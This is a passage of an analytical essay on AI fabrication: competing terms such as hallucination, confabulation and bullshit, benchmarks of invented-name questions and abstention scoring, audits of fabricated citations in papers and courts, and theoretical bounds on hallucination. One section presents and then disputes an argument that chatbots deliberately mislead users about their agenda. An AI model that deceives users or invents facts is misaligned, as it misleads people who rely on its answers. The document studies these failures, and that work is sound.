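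In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison accepts that chatbots have no opinions, feelings or sense of self. He still prefers to warn people that they lie, because he thinks misleading users is the most direct harm chatbots do. His argument is about what to tell beginners, and it doesn't show that a model has the beliefs or intentions of a liar.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a philosophical term with his essay *On Bullshit*, which first appeared in 1986. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt's bullshitter, like a student holding forth about a book he hasn't read, doesn't care whether what he says is true, and he hides that he isn't trying to get things right. He may still be right, since "bullshit need not be false", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

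Confabulation is a term from psychiatry and neurology. Typically, a patient with a gap in memory fills it with a false story and sincerely believes it. The journalist Benj Edwards proposed the word for chatbots in 2023, citing a "creative gap-filling principle". His definition mentions the gap and the lack of any intention to deceive, but not the sincere belief. (Kim and colleagues' "confabulation" is a separate technical sense.)

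An error requires no state of mind, since even a thermometer can be wrong. Pantsar and Fabry distinguish a chatbot's factual mistakes from software bugs, in which a program doesn't run as its programmers intended. A chatbot usually makes factual mistakes while its software is running normally, because the model didn't learn the patterns needed for a correct answer in training.

Errors can start from someone else's joke. *New sources of inaccuracy?* recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The error arose when the summary presented the bees as real, not when the humorist invented them.

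### The argument that ChatGPT's output is bullshit

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that "bullshit" is the accurate word. They define it as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which is not. Frankfurt's explicit definition describes the hard kind, but some of his examples seem soft. In one, Fania Pascal told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over, and she was surely not trying to deceive him about her knowledge of dogs.

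Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs as follows.

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, its design determines them. Its developers designed it to produce convincing text, not accurate text, so again it does not intend to convey truths.
4. Anything that produces meaningful text that looks capable of being true, without intending to convey truths, is a soft bullshitter.
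5. Therefore ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter.

Step 4 mentions text to exclude rocks, which also have no intention of conveying truths. The conclusion applies to correct answers as well as false ones, since a skilled bullshitter says plenty of true things. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument in Scientific American, argues that ChatGPT and similar programs cannot care about truth.

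Hicks and colleagues argue more tentatively for hard bullshit.

1. ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and its developers honed that function in a process much like artificial selection.
2. A function acquired in this way gives a system goals, and perhaps intentions.
3. To perform this function, ChatGPT has to seem like a speaker with beliefs and intentions of its own, which in many cases it is not.
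4. It therefore aims to mislead people about its agenda, which is hard bullshit.

They concede that the second step depends on controversial views about the mind. They offer an alternative, Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is the practice of attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps predict its behaviour.

They also think that the word "hallucination" leads engineers to the wrong remedy, because it suggests that the model misperceives and that connecting it to real sources should help. Against this, they cite tests from 2023 in which GPT-4 still made mistakes when connected to mathematical software. That evidence is old, and retrieval does reduce errors.

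### Objections to the bullshit argument

Steps 2 and 4 of the argument for soft bullshit apply too broadly, because they also cover a pocket calculator, which displays meaningful results that can be true or false and has no intentions. If lacking any intention to convey truths is enough, a calculator that correctly displays "2 + 2 = 4" is bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues could reply that engineers designed the calculator to be accurate. But then design matters even for things without intentions, and the whole argument depends on what they say about ChatGPT's design in step 3.

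Step 3 is open to dispute. Hicks and colleagues infer the system's purpose from next-token prediction, but developers also fine-tune chatbots with human feedback, and Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of that fine-tuning. This is a particular problem for the argument about hard bullshit, because if selecting for human-sounding text gives a system the goal of sounding human, then selecting for accuracy should give it the goal of accuracy.

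A decent reply is that human raters reward answers that look right, which is what a bullshitter aims for. This reply works when raters don't check the facts, but much less well when developers reward only answers that pass an automatic check, such as a calculation with a known result. So I think whether step 3 is true depends on how developers trained the particular model.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, reaches a similar conclusion. On her account, a model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the answer is true. Models can do this, but suitable guardrails can prevent it. A natural example would be a system that looks up every citation before giving it to a lawyer.

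Models may also represent truth internally. According to *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024), one technical use of that word refers to a mismatch between the confidence of a model's answer and a signal of truthfulness that researchers read from its internal state. Such signals count against the claim by Hicks and colleagues that these systems aren't designed to represent the world at all, but they don't show that a model is concerned with truth. Frankfurt's bullshitter may know a great deal, but he is a bullshitter because his knowledge doesn't control what he says. To refute the charge of bullshit, researchers would need to show that these signals influence a model's answers in the right way.

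Pantsar and Fabry's reply to the argument for hard bullshit is convincing. Hard bullshit requires an actual intention to mislead, and a program doesn't have one just because people find it useful to describe it that way. If the intention belongs to the developers, the claim is about OpenAI rather than ChatGPT, and Pantsar and Fabry know of no evidence that OpenAI meant to deceive users about what they were talking to.

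Their objection to soft bullshit is weaker. They say that the definition presupposes an agenda, which ChatGPT lacks. But the definition requires only the absence of an intention to mislead people about an agenda. Anything without an agenda trivially meets that condition, including the calculator, which is a problem for the definition.

In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) propose that chatbots play a "language game of bullshit", which they study with statistical text analysis. Such methods might show that a chatbot writes like a bullshitter, but they can't show that it is indifferent to truth, because a sincere person can write in the same style.

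### The case against all three metaphors

Pantsar and Fabry reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They start from conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that a metaphor helps us understand one subject by mapping a more familiar one onto it. They say a metaphor can fail in three ways: the subjects may be too different, a workable mapping between them may not exist, or the supposedly familiar subject may itself be unclear.

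They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Chatbots have no conscious experience, perception doesn't map onto producing language, and researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. Researchers also disagree about what confabulation is. Narrowing the word to false memories of one's own past wouldn't help, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, and there is no evidence that chatbots do. "Bullshit" fails because chatbots lack the activities and agendas of human speakers.

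Pantsar and Fabry respond to the objection that their criticism of these metaphors is a quibble about language. They argue that metaphors guide research, and that users who take them literally may credit a chatbot with understanding or feelings and rely on it for delicate personal advice. They suggest plain words such as "wrong" and "factually incorrect". They note that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that "hallucination" can give people a mistaken picture of how a model learns, but kept using the term. They suspect a commercial motive. In the abstract of the paper's 2026 version, they name only hallucinating and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors.

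Pantsar and Fabry's case is strong against explaining a chatbot's mistakes by analogy with a human mind, but much weaker against using a technical term with its own definition. They themselves write about software "bugs", a term nobody takes literally. The plain alternatives also lose information. "Wrong" covers a slightly inaccurate date as well as an invented court case, and it doesn't cover a claim that happens to be true although the model had no basis for it. The worry about the public remains, since people who read about "AI hallucinations" in a newspaper will rarely have seen the technical definition.

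### Are hallucinations more like stories?

Sui and colleagues defend the term "confabulation" because they think the behaviour has some value. They argue that models have a "narrative impulse" similar to that of people, who often fill gaps in what they know with a coherent story. To test this, they measured narrativity, or how story-like a text is. They trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories, and used the probability it assigned to "story" as a score from 0 to 1.

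They applied it to three collections of conversational replies already labelled for hallucination. The table gives the mean scores for wholly hallucinated and truthful replies, leaving out partial hallucinations. The last column, calculated here from their figures, divides the difference between the two means by the typical spread of the scores.

| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Truthful | Difference in standard deviations |
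|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | About 0.6 |
| BEGIN | People and older models, including GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 | About 0.5 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (hallucinated replies) | 0.655 | 0.638 | About 0.1 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher on narrativity in every collection, but the largest gap is in replies written by people. In HaluEval, where the hallucinations come from ChatGPT, the difference is tiny. Sui and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the hallucination label, counting partial hallucinations as hallucinations. Its coefficients imply a 59% chance of the label for a reply with a narrativity of 0 and a 73% chance for one with a narrativity of 1, a modest difference across the full scale. More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent, but that regression had a pseudo-R² of only 0.004, so narrativity is almost no help in predicting how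 coherent a given reply is.

Labelling may explain part of the result. Šekrst cites a definition by Nouha Dziri, the lead researcher behind FaithDial and BEGIN, that counts unsupported opinions and emotions as hallucinations. If the annotators used a similar rule, they would have marked even a true personal anecdote as a hallucination, and anecdotes are story-like. The models are also very old, and current ones may behave differently. Narrativity can't separate fabrication from either truth or fiction anyway, because a true report can be a story and an invented citation usually isn't one.

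### Which of the words separate a fabrication from fiction?

The perceptual sense of "hallucination" does not help to classify the earlier sentence crediting the non-existent Dorothea Wexcombe with showing that salt paid for Lübeck's walls. The short story, the essay answer and the student's thesis can all contain that sentence without anyone having had an experience of Wexcombe.

Lying differs from fiction. A novelist and the student both know that Wexcombe doesn't exist, but only the student intends his reader to believe she does. The historian who misread the label isn't lying, because she believes what she writes. A model that gives the sentence to an essay writer would be lying only if it believed the sentence was false and intended to deceive, and we can't establish either from its output alone.

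The concept of soft bullshit doesn't distinguish hallucination from fiction. A novelist usually doesn't care whether a sentence in her novel is true of the real world, and she doesn't intend to mislead readers about what she is doing, so her novel is soft bullshit by Hicks and colleagues' definition. They also say that ChatGPT bullshits whenever it produces output, so a short story and an essay answer both count as bullshit. The definition of hard bullshit excludes the novelist because she isn't hiding her agenda. Fisher's version applies only to fact-seeking prompts, so it excludes a requested story.

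Frankfurt's notion of bullshit fits best when the user supplies the name. If a student in an oral exam is asked what Wexcombe showed and answers smoothly without having heard of her, he is bullshitting. He doesn't know whether the book exists, and he answers without caring whether he is right. The model's answer looks just like his, but people dispute whether the model shares his indifference.

Whether confabulation differs from fiction depends on whether the definition includes belief. The clinical confabulator believes his story, unlike a novelist. Edwards's looser definition covers anyone who fills a gap with plausible detail without wishing to deceive, which describes a good deal of novel-writing. The historian believes her footnote, but she isn't a typical confabulator, because a label misled her and she had no gap in her memory to fill.

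The sentence is false of the real world in all five cases, so error distinguishes them only if we also ask whether someone presented the sentence as true of the real world. By that test, the essay answer contains an error but the short story doesn't. The same test applies to *R v J*, the non-existent precedent in the prosecutor's record. Rose reports that the child's barrister accepted that several of the legal principles attributed to it were uncontroversial. The record could therefore be right about those principles but wrong about their source, whatever the prosecutor believed or intended.

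## Measuring fabrication: questions about invented things, and audits of citations

To count fabrications, researchers have to establish that something does not exist, and they have two main ways of doing so. They can make up a name and ask a model about it, as a tester might ask what Dorothea Wexcombe showed in *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck*. This shows how the model responds to an invention that someone else supplies. They can also look up names that are already published, such as the titles in a bibliography. This finds inventions that a model probably produced itself and that an author left in.

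### Asking about things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) takes the first approach on a large scale. It contains 62,411 names that look like technical terms, events, places or creative works but, as far as Jung and Gonen could establish, do not refer to anything that exists.

The researchers began with 17 collections of real names, ranging from diseases and legal terms to festivals and elections. To make a new technical term, their software cuts real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the pieces, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with blended words or words from other terms, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". For events and titles, the software separates patterns that recur in many names, such as "Battle for", from rarer, more distinctive words, such as "Wagner",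 and recombines them into new names such as "Battle for Wagner".

Some of these combinations will be real by accident, so Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents used to train language models. They tried four capitalization patterns and threw out any name that appeared even once. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates, more than a quarter. They then thinned out events and titles that reused the same pattern too often.

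The questions differ in how much they presuppose. "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" does not presuppose that the term exists, but "When was 'X' first introduced?" does. Others ask what X means or where it took place. For some of the technical terms, Jung and Gonen also asked why X has its name, what people use it for and how it differs from related concepts.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. Abstaining here includes expressing doubt, challenging the question, asking for context and suggesting that the user meant something else. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not abstain. To check the judge, four people labelled 120 replies, and the model's verdicts agreed with theirs about as well as the people agreed with one another.

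Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six on the full set and the rest on smaller subsets. The table shows hallucination rates for some of the 23 on a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
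| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning effort) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

GPT-OSS shows the effect of presupposition most clearly. It almost never says an invented term is real when asked whether the term exists, but it usually accepts the term as real when asked where it comes from. The effect isn't universal, since Llama does better on questions about dates and places than on questions about existence. Models also differ greatly overall, with Gemma 3 hallucinating in 73% of its replies on the full set and Llama 3.1 8B in 7%.

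Bigger models did not reliably do better. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got worse at 32 billion. Specialist training did not reliably help either. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated about 90% of the time on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was built on.

Low fabrication rates can come from general caution. The three models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstaining replies by hand and still found false or invented claims in 11 of them. In one example, Qwen 3 8B replied that there was no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", then added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

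These results are weak evidence about the best chatbots of late 2026, because most of the 23 models are small, none were among that autumn's leading models, and none had access to the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain correctly when they can search, probably because the search finds nothing. They point out that many users can't rely on search, for instance where privacy rules forbid sending queries to a search engine.

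HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, includes an earlier test of the same kind. One part uses names made by scrambling the words of real ones, such as those of plants and medicines. Another uses names invented by language models, including those of businesses such as Storyhouse, a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong. Jung and Gonen object that most earlier tests like this cover few fields or depend on model-generated names, which makes them hard to extend.

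PhantomBench invents names mechanically, and some of them are odd. Few people would take "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" for a real event. Two raters scored the invented events and titles at 2.6 out of 5 for sounding like a specific proper name, against 3.6 for rare real ones. The odd names probably make the test easier, because models hallucinated somewhat more about names that looked plausible. Models could hallucinate more about a well-made invention like "Sarah Chen of EFF" than about most of the names in PhantomBench.

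### Is a name empty because nobody has written it down?

Jung and Gonen treat a name as non-existent if it does not appear in Dolma. They reason that real terms and events nearly always leave a record somewhere, and that a collection this large would include it. This is surely right for a famous battle, but much less certain for a short film festival in Melbourne. Dolma also has nothing from after 2023.

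To check how much it matters if some of the invented names already exist, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for 2,260 of them. It flagged 104, or 4.6%, as existing. Leaving those out hardly changed any model's hallucination rate, though any particular name on the list might still belong to something real.

I think technical terms raise a harder problem, because a phrase nobody has written before can still be meaningful and even apply to something real. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug with known side effects on the skin, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. A doctor who had never seen the phrase would take it to mean dermatitis caused by levamisole, and would not be making anything up. If a model gives that explanation as its own reading of the words, the judge should count it as an abstention. If the model states the same explanation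 as fact, it fails. This problem doesn't arise with "Battle for Wagner", because knowing what the words mean isn't enough to know when or where a battle took place.

Whether absence from a corpus is a flawed criterion or the right one also depends on the definition of hallucination. Bang and colleagues define it by disagreement with the training data, so a model hallucinates if it describes a real festival that its training data never mentions. But Dolma is only a stand-in for the training data of the models in the study. Jung and Gonen identify only OLMo-7B as trained on that version of Dolma. If hallucination is instead defined by disagreement with the facts, the festival must not exist, and a search of documents can only make that likely.

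Jung and Gonen write that "providing any information about a non-existent concept is hallucination by definition". Taken literally, this would count a short story about the Battle for Wagner as hallucination. Their procedure is more reasonable, because every prompt is a plain factual question rather than a request for a story. The judge's instructions define failure as giving information about the term "as if it exists, without sufficient caveats or uncertainty". If a model replied, "I know of no such battle, but here is how it might go in a fantasy novel", the opening words would count as a caveat. If it simply began a story, the judge would have no rule to apply, since its instructions don't mention fiction.

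An openly fictional answer should not count as a fabrication, because it does not present the battle as real, though it may still be a bad answer for someone who wanted a date. Since the test contains no requests for fiction, a low score doesn't show that a model can distinguish them from factual questions. To test that, a researcher would have to use each name in both a factual question and a request for a story, and see whether the model abstains on the first and writes freely on the second.

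### Scoring wrong answers against abstentions

Most tests of factual accuracy use questions about real things, so a model can fail without naming anything that doesn't exist. They are relevant here because some give credit for admitting ignorance. The best-known current example comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

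A grading model puts each reply into one of four classes. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues then compute two figures:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly among the questions it fails to get right. Take two imaginary models that each face 100 questions:

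| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Cautious model | 40 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 30 | 17% |

Their net scores are equal, although the bold model gives three times as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate can also mislead, because it can rise when a model learns more correct answers. Suppose the bold model learns the answers to the ten questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 70 correct answers and the same 30 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate rises from 75% to 100%.

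The net score also sets a threshold for when a model should answer. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which beats the zero for abstaining only if *q* is above one half. Under plain accuracy scoring, guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. A threshold of one half is low for a lawyer who wants a precedent. Deducting nine points for a wrong answer would raise it to 90%.

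When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36. Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current version, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gain is more impressive because the new version, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

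Much of this progress comes from answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.2's net score of 67, with 79 correct answers in 100, implies about 12 wrong ones. It therefore answers wrongly on between 51% and 63% of the questions it doesn't get right, allowing for rounding. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar hallucination rate of 54% on the older version of the test, down from 60% for the model it replaced, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

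Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model also answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. For Gemini, those are at most 55 in 100, so a rate of 4.2% means no more than about two wrong answers per 100 questions. The article's summary is therefore mistaken when it says that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Fable 5.2 gives about six times as many wrong answers but has a higher net score. Someone who checks every answer may prefer Fable, while someone who can't check would do better with Gemini.

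The third-lowest rate, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much. The figures also don't separate fabrication from other errors. A model that names a real Privy Council case from the wrong year loses the same point as one that invents a case. The instruction to abstain when in doubt also helps the models, and most users don't give it.

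### Looking up 111 million references

Neither kind of test catches names that a model invents during ordinary work. Audits of bibliographies can, because references can be checked against catalogues of academic works. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections, covering papers from 2020 onward.

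Zhao and colleagues searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and found a sufficiently similar title for 95.1% of the references. Many of the others were not academic works, or the software had misread their titles. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to set aside the non-academic ones, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. They then extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, leaving 1.54%. They looked those up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if there was a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with that title.

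Many real works remain unmatched after all these steps, so Zhao and colleagues compared the unmatched share of references over time. It stayed fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose sharply. They treat the earlier level as the normal rate of human and software error, and count only the excess above it as hallucination. As a hypothetical example, if 1.0% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4% did so later, the estimate would be 0.4%, or four references in every thousand. This method estimates how many references are probably invented but does not identify which ones.

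| Collection | Fields | Papers examined | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology, peer-reviewed | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

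From these figures, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. "Roughly 150,000" would better reflect the uncertainty. Their data end in August, so the last four months are a projection, and nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a tenth of recent papers.

They call the estimate conservative, which is partly justified because they count only invented titles, and a fabricated title that several authors have copied passes the Google Scholar check as real. But the excess would also include the effect of anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. The evidence that language models are the main cause is good, though indirect. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship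 holds for individual papers.

The invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions, most of them real, without checking each one. Journals seldom remove the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

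Many of the invented works are attributed to real people. Some of the names are invented too, since authors named in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than other cited authors to match an existing researcher's profile. The names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

### What the invented references look like

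*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies each of 100 false references by its most conspicuous defect. The references appeared in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The detection company GPTZero had found them by scanning 4,841 papers with its software and having people check what it flagged.

- Total fabrication (66) means that nothing matches a real work. One example credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments.
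- Partial corruption (27) mixes real and false details, such as a real paper with the wrong authors.
- Identifier hijacking (4) attaches a working link or catalogue number to a false reference, so that a reader who clicks on it arrives at some other, real paper.
- Placeholders (2) have gaps that nobody filled. One names its author as "Firstname Lastname".
- Semantic hallucination (1) is a title that sounds right for the field but belongs to no paper.

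The categories overlap, since most totally fabricated references also have titles that sound right for their field. Ansari's definition of total fabrication includes an invented venue, but the article by Smith and Doe supposedly appeared in a real journal. He reports that all 100 references fail in more than one way, but this may follow from his procedure, in which he gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category. He also did all the coding himself, and nobody else checked his consistency. The distinction between invented works and corrupted real ones is still useful.

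The NeurIPS count is lower than the large audit's estimate. At the average of 30 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' arXiv rate implies about one invented reference for every nine papers, while GPTZero confirmed about one for every 48. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference, because peer review could have filtered out some careless papers. It may also be partly because GPTZero had to establish each case separately, which Zhao and colleagues did not.

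### Typing mistakes, obscure works and corrupted details

Human authors made mistakes in references long before ChatGPT, and a strict search will mistake a slip for an invention. Researchers deal with this by tolerating small differences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, studied 17,842 papers from three series of conferences on language processing, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They measured the similarity of two titles as

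1 − d / (length of the longer title),

where *d* is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. They required a similarity of at least 0.9, so a title of 60 characters could contain six wrong letters and still match.

Even so, most of the papers their software flagged were false alarms. It found suspicious references in 2,950 papers, but Sakai and colleagues confirmed a non-existent work in only 295 when they checked by hand. The others were flagged mostly because of misread PDFs and failed title matching. Only about one in 18 papers with a single suspicious reference had a real problem, so accusing an author because of one unmatched title would very likely be a mistake. Among papers with four or more suspicious references, about three in four had a real problem.

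The trend holds even with this caution. Sakai and colleagues confirmed that 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 had at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist. At EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the study, 3.7% of papers were affected. The researchers regard these counts as minimums, partly because they looked only at references that mentioned an ACL-family conference or arXiv.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, provide the cleanest comparison with the time before chatbots, though on a small scale. They checked references from the 2021 and 2025 editions of four high-performance computing conferences, ignoring misspellings and a few missing words. They found no references to untraceable titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread across 13 papers and all four conferences. A few of the 38 are rephrased titles of real papers. If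 ordinary carelessness produced references like these, a few should have appeared in 2021.

Citations of real works with wrong details are the hardest to classify, and the counts depend heavily on how researchers treat them. One NeurIPS paper cites *MuSR*, a real paper on testing how models reason. The reference leaves out two of its authors, adds one who did not work on it, and gives the wrong conference and year. Ansari counts this as a hallucination. It would probably also count under Sakai and colleagues' rule, because at least two important details are wrong. Zhao and colleagues would not count it, because the title exists. Bienz and colleagues would not count it either, because the paper is easy to find and only one of the four listed authors is false.

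Errors of this sort are common even when models can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the bibliographic details of 931 real papers, giving each paper's title and one or two of its authors. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Counting every wrong page number as a hallucination would therefore give a total many times higher than counting only non-existent works. The narrower count is the better measure of fabrication, because a student can still find a real paper from the garbled reference to *MuSR* but will find nothing when looking for the article by Smith and Doe.

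### Did a model write it?

An invented reference does not prove that someone used AI. None of the papers that Bienz and colleagues checked acknowledged using AI to produce citations, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use. They found a web address ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, but it belonged to a correct reference. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, and an author could have copied the reference from there in good faith. Even "Firstname Lastname" might come from a person who typed it as a reminder and forgot to replace it.

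For this reason, the evidence that language models are responsible for fabricated references is much stronger for the total than for any single reference. The rise after 2022, the correlation with AI-sounding prose and the clean record of the 2021 conferences all support this explanation, but they cannot establish whether a particular author used a chatbot.

Judges can ask lawyers about suspect citations, but counts of court cases have other weaknesses. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers who had submitted 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations faced sanctions of more than $110,000. Damien Charlotin's database, the best-known worldwide list of such cases, collects decisions in which invented material came to a court's attention. These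 lists miss false citations that nobody notices, so some of the growth could be due to opponents and judges learning to check.

Lists of court cases also have no baseline like Zhao and colleagues', because nobody kept a comparable count of non-existent precedents before chatbots. If *R v J* was only the prosecutor's mistake, it counts as a false citation but not as an AI hallucination.

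## Why models invent names, and whether they register that a name is unknown or fictional

A model that lacks information could write "I don't know", and some models often do. An explanation of fabrication therefore has to cover both why pretraining produces false statements and why post-training doesn't replace all of them with abstentions. Researchers have also found signs inside several models that a name is unfamiliar, yet these models sometimes invent details anyway.

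### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow a pattern. For example, a model that has seen enough sums can work out a new one. Others are arbitrary, like a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model (one fresh from pretraining) that predicts text well must get a certain share of arbitrary facts wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

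The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her catch. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught yet is about 20%. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text occur only once, about a fifth of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be new.

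The result also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model gives groups of statements about as much probability as they have in real text. In the example, it gives about a fifth of its probability to birthday statements it has never seen. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements.

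Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can abstain. They published a revised version in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **N** is the number of training examples.
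- **sr**, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- **E** is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their share of real text.

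The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that the training data contain no errors. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training data.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only example giving that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.20. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If δ is 0.02, the model must give a wrong date in at least 16% of its responses (0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0.02 = 0.16). With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be about 0.90 and the bound would be useless.

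The singleton rate is a share of examples, not people. If a text gives Einstein's birthday eight times and the birthdays of two obscure people once each, the rate is two in ten, even though two of the three people appear only once.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the group of likely answers too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would reduce its average penalty, so training pushes the total towards the correct value. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient learning method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate hardly above the singleton rate, so a calibrated model needn't do much worse than the bound.

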